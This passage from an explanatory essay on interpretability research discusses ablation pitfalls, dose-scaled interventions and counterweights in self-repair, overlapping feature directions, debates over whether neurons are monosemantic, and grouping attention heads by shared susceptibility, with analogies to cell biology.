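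Joint tests like these are much easier in networks than in cells, but the number of combinations grows quickly with the size of the set. The heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 sets of three. The growth method needs only 284 evaluations, two for each candidate and two shared by all, but it works only if the researcher already knows which set to remove.

### Ablations outside the normal range

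Even when no other part compensates, an ablation can put the network in a state that never occurs in normal use. Later units may depend on a head's average output as a constant, as with the neurons that Yavuz set to zero. Wang and colleagues suggest this as one reason setting heads to zero gave them noisy results. Rushing and Nanda found that, in one model, zeroing a head in the last attention layer could raise the score of the correct token even when the head had been supporting it.

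Ahmad and colleagues put different ablations on a common scale by treating each as a dose. They used pairs of statements that differ only in whether they are true. If a neuron has the value t on the statement the model is reading and p on its partner, setting the neuron to v gives

dose = (2v − t − p)/(t − p)

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 gives the neuron its value from the partner statement. Suppose a neuron is 4 on the true statement and 2 on the false one:

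| Neuron set to | Dose on the true statement | Dose on the false statement |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | −1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −1 | 1 |
| 0 | −3 | 3 |

Setting the neuron to zero doesn't remove its signal. It makes the signal three times as strong on both statements, and also reverses it on the true one. Setting the neuron to its average over a whole dataset may not remove the signal either, because that average may differ from the midpoint of a particular pair.

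Biologists run a similar risk when they expose cells to a hormone concentration that never occurs in the body, because they may learn little about the hormone's normal role from the response. They often don't know how much of a drug reaches its target, whereas researchers studying a network can calculate the dose for every input.

Choosing doses also helps to explain self-repair. A backup that switches on after an ablation would do nothing until the original signal had fallen far enough. A component that always opposes the signal, which Ahmad and colleagues call a counterweight, would change in proportion to the dose. If a signal adds 1 to a score and a counterweight subtracts 0.7, the two paths partly cancel, as in the earlier cases, and removing the signal lowers the score by only 0.3. The counterweight seems to have compensated for the loss, but its opposition simply disappeared with the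 signal.

The team tested four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the preference for the right answer. The team varied these neurons and measured the contributions of 81 later components. The contributions of 68 components changed reliably with the dose, and 52 of these components were counterweights. Straight lines fitted to three doses predicted the contributions at two new doses with a typical error of 9 percent of each component's range.

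In GPT-2's name circuit, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the same rule, and all seven were counterweights. This is good evidence that much apparent self-repair is present before any ablation, but it does not rule out backups that switch on only after a larger change. In the small network, b stays at zero until a falls below one half, so tests that kept a above that value would miss this backup. The straight-line rule also held only between doses of −1 and 1, and the response levelled off beyond −1.

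### Exact settings and almost exact repeats

Biologists have to use large perturbations because small ones can disappear in the noise, as Thomaseth and colleagues showed in simulations of Western blots. Network researchers rarely face this trade-off, because they can set and read every value exactly. They can therefore make a small change to measure how a component behaves near its normal value, then a large one to look for backups. In the small network, lowering a from 1 to 0.9 also lowers the output from 1 to 0.9, which shows a contribution that can't be seen when a is removed completely.

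The *Neuron Persona Library* reports that about a third of the replies obtained under strong pushes change when the model processes the same prompt in a different batch. Rounding is a likely cause, because the order of additions can vary with the batch. A tiny difference can change one word, which then affects the rest of the reply. The clearest effects were more stable. Of 580 replies in which the model clearly described itself as someone else, 536 recurred in all three batch layouts. Measuring the score of a single next token keeps differences from building up over a long reply.

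### Features whose directions overlap

An experimenter can set a head's output or a neuron's activation alone, but a feature may be a direction across many units, and changing one such feature can change others. A feature's reading is the dot product of the activations and its direction. If two features have directions of length 1 and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.5, pushing the activations one unit along the first direction raises the first reading by 1 and the second by 0.5.

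This resembles a drug that inhibits its target and also half inhibits another protein. A researcher who doesn't know about the second effect will credit the first feature with consequences of the second, which is the error that doubled the strength of a link in the MAPK example. In the network, however, the researcher can calculate a correction. Pushing 4/3 along the first direction and −2/3 along the second gives

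change in the first reading = 4/3 − ½ × 2/3 = 1

change in the second reading = ½ × 4/3 − 2/3 = 0

Combining two drugs could in principle do the same, but researchers rarely know drug effects precisely enough. The correction in the network also requires knowing the second direction. If nobody has identified it, the push remains non-selective, and there is no sign of a problem.

When a layer represents enough features, even complete knowledge of them may not make it possible to change one alone. For example, if two units represent three features whose directions are 120 degrees apart, any change to the activations that leaves the second and third readings the same must be zero, because those two directions span the plane. The first reading therefore cannot change either. The same holds in larger spaces whenever the directions of the features that must stay fixed span the whole space. The objection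 is therefore true for some features in superposition, because no setting of the activations in that layer can change one and leave all the others exactly as they were.

This doesn't always matter in practice. A later unit that responds only to readings of at least 0.6 would not respond to the change of 0.5 in the first example. Researchers can check whether the change affects a particular later component by patching only the route to that component.

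### Are neurons less mixed than researchers thought?

This problem is worse the more often networks mix unrelated features. Anthropic (2023) argued that the neuron is not a natural unit for people to understand, because many neurons respond to seemingly unrelated inputs. For example, one neuron in an image classifier responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars.

Cammarata now argues that researchers misread much of this evidence. Early checks of the language model Qwen3-32B treated each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". About 90 percent of poles had one main job, about 7 percent had two related ones, and 2 to 4 percent remained unexplained. These shares depend on how many weak activations a researcher counts and on what qualifies as one job.

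Cammarata found that some neurons that seem to mix unrelated jobs had developed from a single job during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". In the image classifier that supplied early examples of mixed neurons, later improvements to the architecture made 99 to 100 percent of the last layer's neurons easy to interpret, with the same model size and training data. This suggests that a shortage of neurons had not made mixing unavoidable. The essay presents its main claim as a working hypothesis, and much of its evidence is judgements about whether a neuron makes sense.

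In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested whether descriptions of neurons predict their behaviour. Given only a description, a judge model could tell with 95 percent accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage, when the alternatives were random text. In a harder test, the judge simulated a neuron's strong activations token by token, and the simulated activations recovered 73 percent of the restorable damage caused by ablating the neuron. The team acknowledges that some neurons are genuinely mixed.

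They found that removing the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations in the parts of the model they studied raised its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by only 2.9 percent. Fewer strong activations at a time should mean less interference. But inneratom-ai objected that this figure came from one model, having found that larger models need more neurons per token. Another reply, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), points to the choice of prompts. Researchers want interpretability partly to explain unexpected behaviour in new situations, so descriptions that work on ordinary text may not be enough.

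Shone and Dunlap studied what neurons add to the output instead of what makes them fire, and found that this contribution keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, most of which represent concepts related to the fact. A single neuron can therefore be easy to perturb and describe without being where the model stores a fact. But in a second study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) changed models' behaviour by adding the output direction of a single chosen neuron, and this worked about as well as methods that need training.

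If each neuron had only one job, neurons would be better targets for perturbation, but some overlap would remain. Each layer of Qwen3-8B has 12,288 neurons, all of which add their outputs to a shared list of 4,096 numbers. At most 4,096 directions in that list can be at right angles to one another, so many neurons must write in overlapping directions. The findings about neurons also concern MLP layers, whereas the heads that complete the name are in attention layers.

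### Grouping heads by shared responses

Biologists often look for groups of related genes without perturbing genes one at a time. In gene co-expression analysis, they measure the activity of many genes under different conditions and group the genes whose activity rises and falls together. The genes in such a group, called a gene module, often share a function.

Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, applied this idea to a small language model with 3 million parameters and 16 attention heads. They varied the text and calculated each head's susceptibility to each token in its context. They considered small shifts of the weights from their trained values, treating a shift as less likely if it worsened the model's predictions. Susceptibility measures how two quantities vary together under these shifts: the overall loss when only one head's weights change, and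 the loss on a particular token relative to the average. A negative value suggests that the head helps to predict the token, and a positive value suggests that the head hinders the prediction.

The result is a table with a row for each token and a column for each head. Here is a made-up example with three heads:

| Token | Head 1 | Head 2 | Head 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second "cat" in "the cat … the cat" | −3 | −2.8 | 0.5 |
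| A repeated surname | −2.5 | −2.4 | 0.3 |
| A space after another space | 0.2 | 0.1 | −2 |
| A closing bracket | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.4 |

Heads 1 and 2 have similar columns, so they may belong to the same circuit for continuing repeated text. The model handles tokens with similar rows in similar ways.

The team plotted the rows on a two-dimensional map, with tokens close together if the 16 heads responded to them in similar ways. During training, repeated sequences separated from the other tokens as the model formed its induction circuit, which predicts how a repeated sequence will continue. The researchers also found a group of spaces and line breaks that they had not been looking for, and concluded that the model counts them. Three more models trained from different starting weights gave similar maps.

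Unlike a search for backups, this approach does not require researchers to know an important head in advance. The small shifts also keep the model closer to its normal behaviour than full ablation does. However, as with gene co-expression, a shared response is only an association, so it cannot show whether one head drives another.

The heads in this model also shared one pattern that accounted for 95 percent of the variation at the end of training. This pattern reflects whether heads in general support or oppose a token. The differences that might distinguish circuits were in the remaining 5 percent. Ablating a candidate group together, and then each member alone, would show whether the heads depend on or replace one another.
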